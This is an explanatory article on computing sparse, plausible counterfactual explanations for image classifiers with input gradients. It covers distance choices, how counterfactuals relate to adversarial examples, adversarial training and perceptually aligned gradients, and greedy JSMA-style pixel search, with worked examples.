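# Computing sparse, plausible counterfactual explanations with input gradients

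## What a sparse and plausible counterfactual is

A counterfactual explanation explains one decision of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, by describing how the input would have to change for the classifier to give a different, chosen answer. The changed input is called the counterfactual. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations for people affected by automated decisions. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000, who learns that £45,000 would have secured it. A loan form has few enough entries for a crude search to work. A photograph can hold hundreds of thousands of numbers, so a search needs some indication of which ones to change, which the classifier's gradient provides.

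Handwritten digits are a convenient first example. A standard picture of a digit has 784 pixels, and each pixel's value, from 0 for background to 1 for full ink, is one feature of the input. Suppose the classifier labels a picture as a 9 and someone wants to know what would have made it a 4, which is then the target class. The search could return four quite different pictures. The first still shows the 9 under a scatter of grey specks, but the classifier labels it as a 4. In the second, the top of the loop has half faded, and two readers could disagree about the digit. The third is a clear 4 in different handwriting, with a different slant and thicker strokes, and nearly every pixel that carried ink in either digit has a new value. The fourth, which is the desired result, keeps the body of the 9 and removes only the few pixels that close its loop.

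*Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* (Schut et al., 2021) shows an unrealistic, an ambiguous and a successful 4, all made from the same 9. The 4 in someone else's handwriting has a different fault. It is flawless as a picture, but the edit hides the change that mattered to the classifier among dozens that did not.

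### The four demands

Validity is whether the classifier assigns the counterfactual to the target class, as it does with the specked 9. Proximity is how small the total change from the original input is, under a stated distance. Sparsity is how few features, regions or concepts the change touches. Plausibility is how closely the counterfactual resembles real data of the target class. It depends on the data manifold, the small part of the input space in which real examples lie. For example, filling 784 pixels with random greys practically always produces static rather than a digit.

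Schut and colleagues put plausibility in terms of probability, and their version also separates the specked picture from the half-faded one. They want the counterfactual $x'$ to be likely among real members of the target class $y'$, and Bayes' rule splits that likelihood into two factors:

$$p(x' \mid y') \propto p(y' \mid x')\; p(x')$$

The classifier estimates the factor $p(y' \mid x')$, the probability of the class given the picture. The other factor, $p(x')$, is how common such pictures are. For the specked 9, the classifier's estimate is high but $p(x')$ is close to zero. The half-faded loop might well appear in real handwriting, but its class probability is near one half. A search guided only by the classifier's confidence controls $p(y' \mid x')$ but not $p(x')$.

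Sparsity can be measured over individual features or over meaningful attributes. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) counts the features whose values differ, so a lower "sparsity" score means a sparser edit. In *CountARFactuals*, Dandl, Blesch and colleagues (2024) divide the same count by the total number of features. Both measures suit a form with twelve entries better than a photograph, where a beard covers thousands of pixels but viewers see it as one change. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) therefore prefer sparsity among meaningful attributes. In their example of a face on the border between "smiling" and "serious", a decisive change to the mouth explains more than a faint adjustment of unrelated pixels, even if the adjustment is smaller.

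### Wachter's objective and the input gradient

Training a classifier and computing a counterfactual are nearly the same calculation with a different unknown. Training looks for the weights $w$, the internal numbers of the model, that make a loss small over the training examples:

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_i \ell\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big) + \rho(w)$$

Here $f_w(x_i)$ is the model's output for example $x_i$, $y_i$ is the correct label, the loss $\ell$ grows as the two diverge, and $\rho$ penalises extreme weights. For a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues keep the weights fixed and solve for the input:

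$$\min_{x'}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\big(f_w(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The squared term is a classification loss, which shrinks as the output approaches the target $y'$, and $d$ is the distance from the original input $x$. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the loss relative to the distance. In practice, one solves for $x'$, then raises $\lambda$ and solves again until the output is close enough to the target. This search can end in a poor local solution, so Wachter and colleagues started it from several random points and kept the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations. Artelt and Hammer (2019), in *On the computation of counterfactual explanations*, generalize the objective to any loss plus a weighted distance.

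Both searches follow a gradient. The training gradient lists how fast the loss changes with each weight. The input gradient lists how fast the loss changes with each feature while the weights stay fixed. The simplest classifier shows the difference. Let its score be $s = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$, let $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ be the probability of the target class, and take $-\log p$ as the loss. Then

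$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_k} = -(1-p)\,x_k, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_k} = -(1-p)\,w_k$$

A blank pixel, with $x_k = 0$, therefore contributes nothing to the training of its own weight. Its entry in the input gradient can still be large, and a large negative entry means that adding ink there would move the picture towards the target class. The formulas are longer in a deep network, but the backward pass used in training also computes the whole input gradient at once, whether it has 784 entries or 150,000. The rates hold only for very small changes, so the search takes a short step against the gradient, recomputes it at the new point and repeats.

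### Three distances

Wachter's objective does not specify the distance $d$, and the choice of $d$ affects how many features the edit changes and by how much. Let the list of changes be $\delta = x' - x$. The L0 distance is the number of nonzero entries in $\delta$, L1 is the sum of their absolute values, and L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares. For an input with five features and the change $\delta = (0,\ 0.3,\ 0,\ -0.4,\ 0)$, L0 is 2, L1 is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, and L2 is $\sqrt{0.09 + 0.16} = 0.5$. A second edit that adds 0.14 to every feature has the same L1 of 0.7, but its L0 is 5 and its L2 is about 0.31.

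| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| (0.14, 0.14, 0.14, 0.14, 0.14) | 5 | 0.7 | 0.31 |

The spread-out edit is smaller than the concentrated one under L2, much larger under L0, and the same size under L1. People still use L1 to get sparse results because the classifier is more sensitive to some features than to others. Under L1, a further change of 0.01 adds the same amount to the distance on every feature, so the smallest edit that reaches the target class changes the feature with the steepest gradient until that feature hits its limit or the gradient shifts. Under L2, each further increment on the same feature adds more than the one before, so spreading the change over several features keeps the distance smaller.

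Wachter and colleagues demonstrated this in 2017 on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from three features: earlier grade-point average, entrance-exam score and race, coded 0 or 1. They looked for changes that would bring each student's prediction to the average. With plain squared L2 distance, and race held to a permitted value, one student with a grade-point average of 2.7 would have needed 8.4, on a scale that normally stops near 4. This happened partly because exam scores span a much wider range than grade averages. They recommend an L1 distance that divides each feature's change by that feature's median absolute deviation, its typical distance from its median. With this distance, all five students they list kept their grade averages, and the student with the 2.7 average needed an exam score of 34.9 instead of 18.3.

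That recipe does not carry over directly to digits. Most pixels are blank in more than half of the pictures, so their median absolute deviation is zero, and the formula divides by it. L1 is also only a loose substitute for counting changed pixels. Sadiku, Wagner and colleagues (2024) compared the two on 1,000 handwritten digits in *S-CFE*. With an L1 penalty, their search changed 115 pixels on average and reached the target class 99.3 per cent of the time. With an explicit limit of 25 changed pixels, it still succeeded 99.1 per cent of the time. However, the L0 count changes in whole-number steps, so it has no useful gradient, and exact optimisation under such a limit is NP-hard.

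### From two terms to four

Nothing in a loss plus a distance keeps the result near real data. Wachter and colleagues saw this themselves: they remark that for images it matters at least as much that the solution comes from a "possible world" as that it lies close to the starting point. Sadiku and colleagues write out the fuller problem, which they call the canonical form. With weights $\gamma$, $\tau$ and $\beta$ on its parts, it reads

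$$\min_{x' \in \mathcal{A}}\ \gamma\,\ell\big(f(x'), y'\big) + \|x' - x\|_2^2 + \tau\,D(x', y') + \beta\,\|x' - x\|_0$$

where $D$ is a distance from real data of the target class, the last term counts changed features, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of permitted values, such as pixels between 0 and 1.

Removing one term at a time shows what each prevents. Without the classification loss, the original 9 is an excellent solution, since it is at zero distance from itself and has no changed features. Without the distance to the original, the few pixels that do change may go from black to white when light grey would have been enough. Without the distance to real data, the search could return the specked 9, which is an adversarial example, an input changed so that the classifier errs, usually without any meaningful change in content. Without the count of changed features, the search could make slight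 changes across the whole picture.

Including a term for a property in the formula does not guarantee that the image will have that property. Sadiku and colleagues made their own grid of 9s turned into 4s, varying the weight on sparsity and plausibility. Sparsity alone produced adversarial images, as expected, but plausibility alone produced images that they call unrealistic. A computed distance to the data is an estimate, so a search can find an image that scores well on it but still looks implausible to a reader.

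A weighted sum also lets a gain on one demand offset a loss on another. Dandl and colleagues keep the four quantities separate and return a set of counterfactuals, leaving out any candidate that another beats on at least one demand and at least matches on the rest. *CounterFlowNet* (2026) multiplies four scores, so a zero on any of them, for instance because the class is wrong, makes the product zero. The demands have hardly changed since 2017, but people still disagree about how much of one to trade for another.

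### Why the demands conflict

Some of these properties support each other. *counterfactuals* (2023), a paper on a software package of that name, notes that changing few features tends to keep a point close to the original, although the two changes in the table above show that this isn't always true. Proximity and validity conflict, because a point close to the original tends to get a similar prediction.

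The harder conflict is between proximity and plausibility. Suppose an input has a single feature, real examples of class A lie between 0 and 2, real examples of class B lie between 8 and 10, and the classifier's decision boundary is at 5. For an original input at 2, the nearest valid counterfactual is just past 5, a change of about 3, but there are no real examples near it. The nearest plausible counterfactual is at 8, a change of 6. Dandl and colleagues illustrate the same conflict in two dimensions, showing that insisting on proximity produces unrealistic counterfactuals if all the dense regions are far from the boundary. Sadiku and colleagues add that this is usually the case, since data near a decision boundary are typically scarce.

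In the toy case, a boundary at 3 or at 7 would classify every real example just as well as one at 5, so a classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to where its nearest counterfactuals lie. Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in current models in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*. They trained linear classifiers on top of pretrained encoders, which are networks that turn a picture or a text into a shorter list of numbers called an embedding. They then used a gradient search to try to flip the predicted class within a fixed radius of each embedding. On chest X-rays, two encoders about one percentage point apart in accuracy differed by 27 points in how often the search succeeded; on handwritten digits the gap was 65 points. Retraining only the linear classifier, which shifts the boundary but leaves the embeddings unchanged, also altered the outcomes.

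Gemou and colleagues then sorted the successful flips by where they ended. Some landed near real examples of the target class, and others crossed the boundary into regions with few examples. Because the search changed embeddings rather than pixels, the result doesn't show what image, if any, corresponds to a flip of the second kind. It does confirm that the geometry of the toy case holds in models far larger than those the field began with.

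### Explaining a model and advising a person

Plausibility helps make the edit readable for someone studying a classifier, but it can be overvalued. Bender and colleagues argue that a poor image that correctly shows which features the classifier uses is more useful than a good-looking one that does not. For example, if a classifier has learned to recognise 4s by a scanner mark in the corner of the page, the right counterfactual for a 9 adds that mark, even though no reader would call the result a 4.

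A person whom a classifier has turned down usually wants advice on what to do. Wachter and colleagues hoped counterfactuals would both explain decisions and provide such advice, and they deliberately left out causal models. Part of their reasoning is sound. An applicant can use a counterfactual to check the file for errors, and correcting a mistyped income doesn't change the other entries, so treating the features as independent does no harm in that case. Artelt and Hammer went further in 2019 and described a counterfactual as a recommendation of what to do. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, warned against that reading, because a counterfactual gives the feature values to reach but not the actions that would reach them. For example, an applicant who changes jobs to earn £45,000 also resets their length of employment to zero, and the bank's classifier may refuse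 them again for that reason.

Predicting such side effects requires causal knowledge. In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) showed that such advice can't be guaranteed to work without the true structural equations, which describe how changing one feature changes others. These equations are generally unknown, so they instead choose actions that succeed with high probability. Changing the classifier's prediction may still be the wrong goal. Sadiku and colleagues mention a patient whose altered symptoms change the predicted COVID-19 diagnosis but not the infection itself.

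## Checking whether the classifier's gradients can be used

With an ordinary image classifier, a search that follows the input gradient usually ends at a picture like the specked 9, often with specks too faint to see. The search isn't malfunctioning when this happens. An adversarial attack looks for a small change that makes the classifier give a different answer, and in a targeted attack the attacker picks that answer in advance. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, state the search for a counterfactual image as

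$$\max_{x' \in [0,1]^d,\ \|x'-x\| \le \epsilon}\ \log p(y' \mid x')$$

This is Wachter's objective with a fixed limit $\epsilon$ on the distance instead of a penalty, and a targeted attack solves the same problem. Boreiko and colleagues point out that Wachter and colleagues noted this equivalence in 2017, and that it caused them no problems because their inputs had very few features. The equivalence matters a great deal for images. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) still describes standard gradient methods as prone to returning adversarial examples.

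### How small changes add up

A linear classifier shows why the number of features matters. Let its score be a weighted sum of $d$ features, each between 0 and 1. Let all the weights be equal and let the weight vector have an L2 length of 1, so that every weight is $1/\sqrt{d}$. Suppose the score has to rise by 5 to reach the target class. If every feature rises by the same amount $t$, then

$$d \cdot t \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = t\sqrt{d} = 5, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = \frac{5}{\sqrt{d}}$$

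For a digit image with 784 features, $\sqrt{d}$ is 28 and each pixel must change by about 0.18 of its range, which produces a visible grey haze. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 features in total. Each needs to change by only about 0.013 of its range, which is roughly three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file and which few people would notice.

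The L2 distance is 5 in both cases. For any linear classifier, the smallest L2 change that reaches the decision boundary is the absolute value of the score divided by the L2 norm of the weights. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) proves this standard result as a lemma. The formula doesn't include the number of features, so the same total change means a smaller average change per feature as the input grows.

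Now suppose the search may change only a few features but may move each of them over its full range. Each one adds $1/\sqrt{d}$ to the score, so the search needs $5\sqrt{d}$ of them, which is 140 for the digit (18 per cent of its features) and about 1,940 for the photograph (1.3 per cent). In the photograph, 1,940 colour values forced to their extremes would be visible, but as meaningless specks. Since the weights are equal, any 1,940 features will do, and nothing in the calculation favours the ones that would form a whisker or a wheel. An L1 penalty wouldn't steer the search towards the sparse edit here, because both edits have the same L1 distance. Goldwasser and Hooker add that a sparsity penalty would rule out some simple and meaningful changes, such as different lighting, which affects every pixel.

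In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) found a similar geometry in deep networks, even though these are not linear and their gradients are far from uniform. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until the classifier was more than 90 per cent confident in a chosen class. They collected many such images and estimated how many independent directions the images vary in. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 features each, in ten classes, the images that an ordinary network confidently assigned to one class varied in about 3,060 directions, while real photographs of a class varied in about 10. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the figures were over 130,000 out of 150,528 directions for the network and roughly 20 for the photographs.

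If the set of images a network classifies as "cat" extends in nearly every direction, it passes close to almost any starting image, so a small change to a picture of a truck can nearly always get it classified as "cat". Salvatore and colleagues calculated this for a toy model in which the set is an ellipsoid. In the 3,072-dimensional space, the expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. Across 18 real networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional sets that lay further from random images. This is a correlation, and nobody has yet trained a network to have low-dimensional classes to test whether this makes it more robust.

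### Adversarial training

A robust classifier is one trained so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input do not alter its answer. The usual way to get one is adversarial training, which replaces each training example with the worst nearby version of it:

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_w(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Before each update of the weights, the training program attacks a batch of labelled examples. It computes the input gradient of the loss for each example and moves the example a short step in the direction that raises the loss. If the total change exceeds the radius $\epsilon$, the program shrinks it to that limit, and it also clips every pixel to the range 0 to 1. It repeats these steps several times, a procedure called projected gradient descent, and then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked examples under their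 original labels. The next batch needs a new attack because the weights have changed. With ten attack steps per batch, training takes about eleven times as many gradient computations as ordinary training.

The training's strength depends on the radius, and its type depends on the distance used to measure that radius. Besides L1 and L2, people often use the L∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single feature.

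### Ordinary and robust classifiers compared

In 2022, Boreiko and colleagues ran the same counterfactual search on an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and on robust networks with the same architecture. The search reached high confidence in the target class on the ordinary network without adding any recognisable feature of that class, but on the robust networks it had to add such features.

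Boreiko and colleagues backed up these pictures with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the feature statistics of two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike. An adversarial example can score well on FID because an invisible edit to a real photograph still looks like a real photograph. They therefore also started from photographs that do not resemble the training data, which an edit must change substantially to score well. The table gives their ImageNet results for counterfactuals within an L2 distance of 12. The accuracy under attack is for changes within an L2 distance of 2.

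| Training of the ResNet-50 | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | FID, test photographs | FID, unusual photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 60.3 |
| L2, radius 3 | 57.9 | 45.7 | 8.4 | 22.8 |
| L∞, radius 4/255 | 62.4 | 18.3 | 9.1 | 34.9 |
| L2, then L1 and L∞ | 57.5 | 44.6 | 7.9 | 23.1 |
| L∞, then L1 and L∞ | 57.6 | 44.5 | 7.8 | 23.3 |

Every robust network does far better than the ordinary one, but the type of training also matters. The network with plain L∞ training keeps the most accuracy of the four, but it is much weaker against L2 attacks, and its counterfactuals from unusual photographs score between those of the ordinary network and the other robust ones. One more pass through the training data, with both L1 and L∞ attacks, raised its score to match the other robust networks but lowered its accuracy by about five points.

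Their test of training strength is less conclusive. On CIFAR-10 they trained the same small network with L2 radii of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Accuracy fell from 91.6 per cent at the smallest radius to 80.6 at the largest. By eye, they judged 0.1 too weak, the middle three about equally good, and 1 worse, with more artefacts. But the average FID for L2 counterfactuals was 34.3 at a radius of 0.1 and between 31.4 and 32.3 at the others, with no sign of a decline in quality at 1. A network with L1 training looked best to them but scored 34.4, no better than the L2 network they had judged too weak. Their recommendation of a moderate radius therefore rests mostly on visual judgement.

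High accuracy under attack doesn't guarantee good counterfactuals either. Among the larger CIFAR-10 networks that they compared, the one with the highest accuracy under L2 attack, 81.7 per cent, had an average FID of 34.9. Another, with 79.9 per cent accuracy, had a better average FID of 19.1. A third network, trained with random noise instead of attacks, withstood 71.4 per cent of attacks, yet its counterfactuals barely differed from the originals and showed little of the target class. These networks differ in size, training data and type of training, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible.

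Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *Clarity*, gave their handwritten-digit classifiers adversarial training but still got poor results from direct gradient searches. Wachter's method failed to produce digits of the target class, and the method of Schut and colleagues produced noisy ones. Their explanation is that the target probability rises very steeply in the empty region between two classes and then levels off near 1. Once a search reaches that plateau, the gradient is almost zero and the search stops, although the picture is still far from any real digit. They show only a handful of digits and don't report the strength of the training, so it may have been too weak. The plateau is still a plausible mechanism, and adversarial training within a small radius would not remove a plateau outside it.

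### Why robust gradients resemble class features

Ordinary training leaves much of the input gradient undetermined. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. Even a simple linear digit classifier's gradient is partly undetermined. If a corner pixel is blank in every training picture, its weight keeps its random initial value. This doesn't hurt accuracy, because the weight is always multiplied by zero, but a counterfactual search may well fill in that pixel.

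Adversarial training removes this freedom. If the corner weight is negative, an attack on a picture of the target class adds ink there to lower the score. If the weight is positive, an attack on a picture of the other class adds ink there to raise it. In both cases the pixel is no longer blank, so the weight receives a training gradient and the update pushes it towards zero.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, extend this idea from blank pixels to every direction in which real data do not vary. "Perceptually aligned" is the field's term for gradients that highlight what a person would consider relevant to the class. At a real image, they split the gradient $g$ of the classifier's output into a part $g_{\text{on}}$ along the data manifold and a part $g_{\text{off}}$ perpendicular to it. If one adds a little random noise of variance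 $\sigma^2$ to each feature, the expected squared change in the output is about $\sigma^2\|g\|^2$, of which the noise off the manifold accounts for $\sigma^2\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2$. The ratio

$$\frac{\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

therefore measures two things at once: how sensitive the classifier is to changes that leave the manifold, and how far its gradient points away from the manifold. A classifier that is robust off the manifold must have a gradient that lies mostly along it.

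That still doesn't explain why adversarial training should reduce the perpendicular part in particular, since an attack may go in any direction. Srinivas and colleagues argue that training can remove this part of the gradient first because doing so doesn't raise the loss on real data. Reducing the part along the manifold does raise the training loss, because changes along the manifold turn one real example into another and the classifier has to respond to them.

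Their experiments on CIFAR-10 fit this account. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, and trained classifiers at increasing levels of robustness. As robustness increased, sensitivity off the manifold fell steadily while sensitivity along it stayed roughly constant. At the highest levels, sensitivity along the manifold fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply with it. They also compared each classifier's gradient with that of a diffusion model, a generative model whose gradient points towards images more typical of real data. The similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then declined. They found the same rise on full-size ImageNet photographs, and both the rise and the decline on a 64-by-64-pixel version. This supports Boreiko and colleagues' visual judgement that a moderate radius works best, although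 their own FID scores do not.

Srinivas and colleagues do not rigorously prove that robust training produces robustness off the manifold, and their diffusion model is only a stand-in for the ideal classifier, whose gradients nobody can compute. They also say that an ideal gradient should highlight only the parts of an image that carry information about the class. When they added a meaningless letter A to pictures of handwritten digits, the robust classifier was far less sensitive to noise on the A than to noise on the digit. With many varied classes, however, every part of an image may carry information about the class. If most pictures of one class show water, for example, the water is informative, and an edit that adds water follows the gradient of even an ideal classifier.

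More recent measurements suggest that the alignment is partial. In the 2026 experiments by Salvatore and colleagues, images that the most robust CIFAR-10 networks confidently assigned to a class still varied in about 250 directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs. Most of the images grown from noise still looked like noise. A network with 43 per cent accuracy under attack produced nothing recognisable, while one with 71 per cent produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, all from its lowest-dimensional classes. Growing a recognisable image from noise is harder than editing a photograph, which already has an object, a background and natural textures. Robust gradients can therefore be good enough for a counterfactual even when they are not good enough to do that.

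### Do counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ in kind?

Since the two searches solve the same problem, some researchers have asked whether "counterfactual" is just another name for an adversarial example. *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) argues that the two are formally equivalent and differ in semantics, meaning what the change signifies to a person. It concludes that satisfactory explanations of deep networks will require ways to interpret their hidden layers. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular counterfactual and adversarial methods are equivalent, derives upper bounds on the distance between their solutions, and checks those bounds on real data sets.

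Freiesleben (2021), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, distinguishes the two formally by their relation to the true label and by how close they must be to the original input. The digits illustrate the first difference. The specked picture is still a 9, so a classifier that calls it a 4 is wrong, and the picture is an adversarial example. Opening the loop of the 9 turns it into a 4, so classifying it as a 4 is correct.

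These positions can be reconciled. Pawelczyk and colleagues compare procedures, and the same procedure can return either a counterfactual or an attack. Freiesleben's first criterion applies to the resulting picture and depends on its true label, which is not part of the objective. A person, or another model standing in for one, therefore has to judge the picture. Some edits don't fit either category well. In *IG²*, Zhuo and Ge (2024) use a gradient search to produce a comparison image for scoring feature importance. They call this image neither a canonical counterfactual nor an attack, because they don't require the change to be small.

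Freiesleben's criterion doesn't determine which edits are good explanations, though. It classes the 9 with an added scanner mark as an adversarial example, yet that picture correctly explains a classifier that relies on the mark. Faint noise that changes an ordinary classifier's answer is also a correct explanation, because the answer depends on such noise, but a person can learn from it only that the classifier is fragile.

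### Explaining a substitute

The main objection to using robust classifiers is that if a company uses an ordinary classifier and trains a robust one to get readable counterfactuals, the counterfactuals explain the robust one. The two may work quite differently. In the ImageNet comparison, the ordinary network was right on 76.0 per cent of the pictures and the L2-trained one on 57.9 per cent. They must have given different answers on at least 18 per cent of the pictures, and what they had learned may overlap even less than their answers did. Explaining the robust classifier also hides the ordinary one's fragility, which is a real property of the classifier in use.

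The objection is correct, but a substitute can still be useful. Counterfactuals from a robust network led Boreiko and colleagues to suspect that it associated a stock-photo watermark with Granny Smith apples. When they added the watermark to test photographs, two ordinary networks also misclassified other objects as Granny Smith apples. The share of the ordinary ResNet-50's "Granny Smith" predictions that were correct fell from 90.3 to 53.2 per cent. The networks had been trained on similar photographs, which probably explains why they shared the fault. A substitute trained on different data would be less informative.

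A counterfactual computed on a substitute classifier is best treated as a hypothesis about the original. Running the original on the edited picture is a weak test, because an ordinary classifier's answer changes so easily that it might change for an unrelated reason. A stronger test is to describe the edit in words, make the same change by other means on new pictures, and compare its effect on the original classifier with that of an unrelated change of similar size, such as a different watermark.

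The same caution applies to methods that use a robust network only as a helper. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) measures distance with robust ImageNet networks, which biases the search towards directions that those networks use internally. Theobald and colleagues avoid the plateau by training new classifiers on compressed versions of the images, but they acknowledge that their method can't explain a classifier that takes the original images as input.

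None of this is a problem if the robust classifier is the one in use, but it is less accurate than an ordinary classifier. The L2-trained ImageNet network was less accurate by about 18 percentage points. The loss can be smaller on easier tasks. On CIFAR-10, the network with the best FID for L2 counterfactuals was 94.0 per cent accurate, compared with 97.4 per cent for an ordinary network of a different design.

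### A quick check

The following check takes about twenty correctly classified test pictures and no new training. The radii and the number of steps come from Boreiko and colleagues.

1. Attack each picture within a small L2 radius, 2 for an ImageNet-sized picture or 0.5 for a CIFAR-10 picture. This is a typical change of less than 0.01 per feature. If nearly every picture changes class, as happened with the ordinary ResNet-50, a plain gradient search will return adversarial examples. For inputs of another size, choose a radius at which a person can't see the change.
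2. If a good share of the pictures keep their class, search for counterfactuals within a larger radius, 12 or 2.5, over 75 steps. Use the second most likely class as the target and leave out all penalties for sparsity and plausibility, since they could hide a bad gradient. Don't insist on a probability of 99 per cent. As Salvatore and colleagues note, robust CIFAR-10 networks are only 60 to 70 per cent confident even in their correct answers.
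3. Show the edited pictures to someone who doesn't know the targets and offer four related classes for each. Guessing would get five out of twenty right on average, and ten or more only about once in seventy attempts. Ask a second person to guess from the unedited pictures, because the runner-up class is sometimes obvious from the start.
4. Repeat the search at several radii for a few pictures. With a usable gradient, features of the target class become stronger as the radius grows. With an unusable one, the confidence rises while the picture shows nothing new, or only more noise.

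Generating images from noise, as Salvatore and colleagues did, is a stricter test. A recognisable image is strong evidence that the gradient is good, but a failure is only weak evidence against it, because even the most robust networks fail this test for most classes.

A classifier that fails the first or third step needs a different approach. One can use adversarial training, replace the model with an ensemble of networks, or add spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply each layer responds to its input. These methods may repair the gradient, but they produce a new classifier. To explain the existing classifier, one can instead search through a generative model, which restricts the edits to realistic images.

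## Changing one feature at a time

When a classifier's gradient is usable, the simplest way to keep an edit sparse is to change one feature at a time and stop once the classifier predicts the target class. This greedy search changes the feature with the largest immediate effect at each step, without checking whether another sequence of changes would need fewer features. It takes less computation than an exact search for the smallest set of features, which is NP-hard.

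The method comes from research on attacks. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, wanted to make a digit classifier err while changing as few pixels as possible. Their Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), which appeared at a conference in 2016, takes its name from the Jacobian, the table of rates at which each of the classifier's outputs changes with each feature. From this table they compute a saliency for every pixel $i$:

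$$S_i = \frac{\partial F_{y'}}{\partial x_i}\ \left|\,\sum_{j \ne y'} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Here $F_j$ is the output for class $j$ and $y'$ is the target class. The saliency is high if adding ink at the pixel raises the target's output and lowers the combined output of the other classes. If either output moves in the opposite direction, the saliency is zero. The outputs are the raw scores, before the network converts them to probabilities. If they were probabilities, which always add up to 1, the second factor would only repeat the first.

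Few single pixels meet both conditions, so Papernot and colleagues choose pixels in pairs. In their example, one pixel raises the target's score at a rate of 5 but also raises the other scores at a rate of 0.1. A second pixel lowers the other scores at a rate of 6 but lowers the target's at a rate of 0.5. Neither pixel meets both conditions alone, but together they raise the target's score at a rate of 4.5 and lower the other scores at a rate of 5.9. The attack sets both pixels to full ink, removes them from the search and recomputes the Jacobian.

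"The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings" (2015) reports tests of JSMA on 30,000 digits, with nine targets each. The attack reached the target in 97.1 per cent of cases, and its successful edits changed an average of 32 of the 784 pixels. A version that erased ink instead of adding it succeeded only 64.7 per cent of the time. In a separate test, 349 people recruited online read original and altered digits. When the attack had changed less than about 14 per cent of the pixels, they identified the original digit correctly about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for unaltered digits. JSMA's edits are therefore valid and sparse, but they don't look like the target class.

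### The greedy search, step by step

Schut and colleagues turned JSMA into a counterfactual method in 2021. They rank features by the input gradient of the classification loss, move the chosen feature by a small step instead of to its limit, and continue until the classifier is highly confident. The algorithm below corrects the sign of their update.

1. Copy the original input $x$ to $x'$ and set an update counter for every feature to zero.
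2. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss $\ell(f(x'), y')$ with respect to $x'$.
3. Among the features with fewer than $n$ updates, pick the feature $i$ with the largest absolute value $|g_i|$.
4. Move it by a fixed step against the gradient: $x'_i \leftarrow x'_i - \delta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$.
5. Clip $x'_i$ to the allowed range and add one to its counter.
6. Stop if the probability of the target class exceeds a threshold $\gamma$ or the search has reached its limit on steps. Otherwise, return to step 2.

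For digits, Schut and colleagues use a step of 0.2, at most five updates per pixel and a threshold of 99 per cent. Five updates can take a pixel from blank to full ink. They limit the total to 3,920 steps, five for each of the 784 pixels. A user can lock a feature that must not change, such as the location of a house.

This example traces the search on a picture with three pixels. Let the target's score be $s = 5x_1 - 4x_2 + x_3 - 1.5$ and its probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. The search starts from $x = (0.7,\ 0.9,\ 0.2)$, where $p$ is 0.20. The step size is 0.2, and each pixel can be updated at most twice. The loss is $-\log p$, so its gradient is $-(1-p)$ times the weights.

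| Step | Gradient | Update | New input | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−4.0, 3.2, −0.8) | raise pixel 1 to 0.9 | (0.9, 0.9, 0.2) | 0.40 |
| 2 | (−3.0, 2.4, −0.6) | raise pixel 1 to 1.1, clip to 1.0 | (1.0, 0.9, 0.2) | 0.52 |
| 3 | (−2.4, 1.9, −0.5) | pixel 1 has no updates left, so lower pixel 2 to 0.7 | (1.0, 0.7, 0.2) | 0.71 |

With a threshold of 50 per cent, the search would have stopped after step 2, with one changed pixel. With a threshold of 99 per cent, it fails, because $p$ is only 0.89 after all six permitted updates. The order of the pixels never changes here because the classifier is linear. In a deep network, each edit can change the order, so the search must recompute the gradient at every step.

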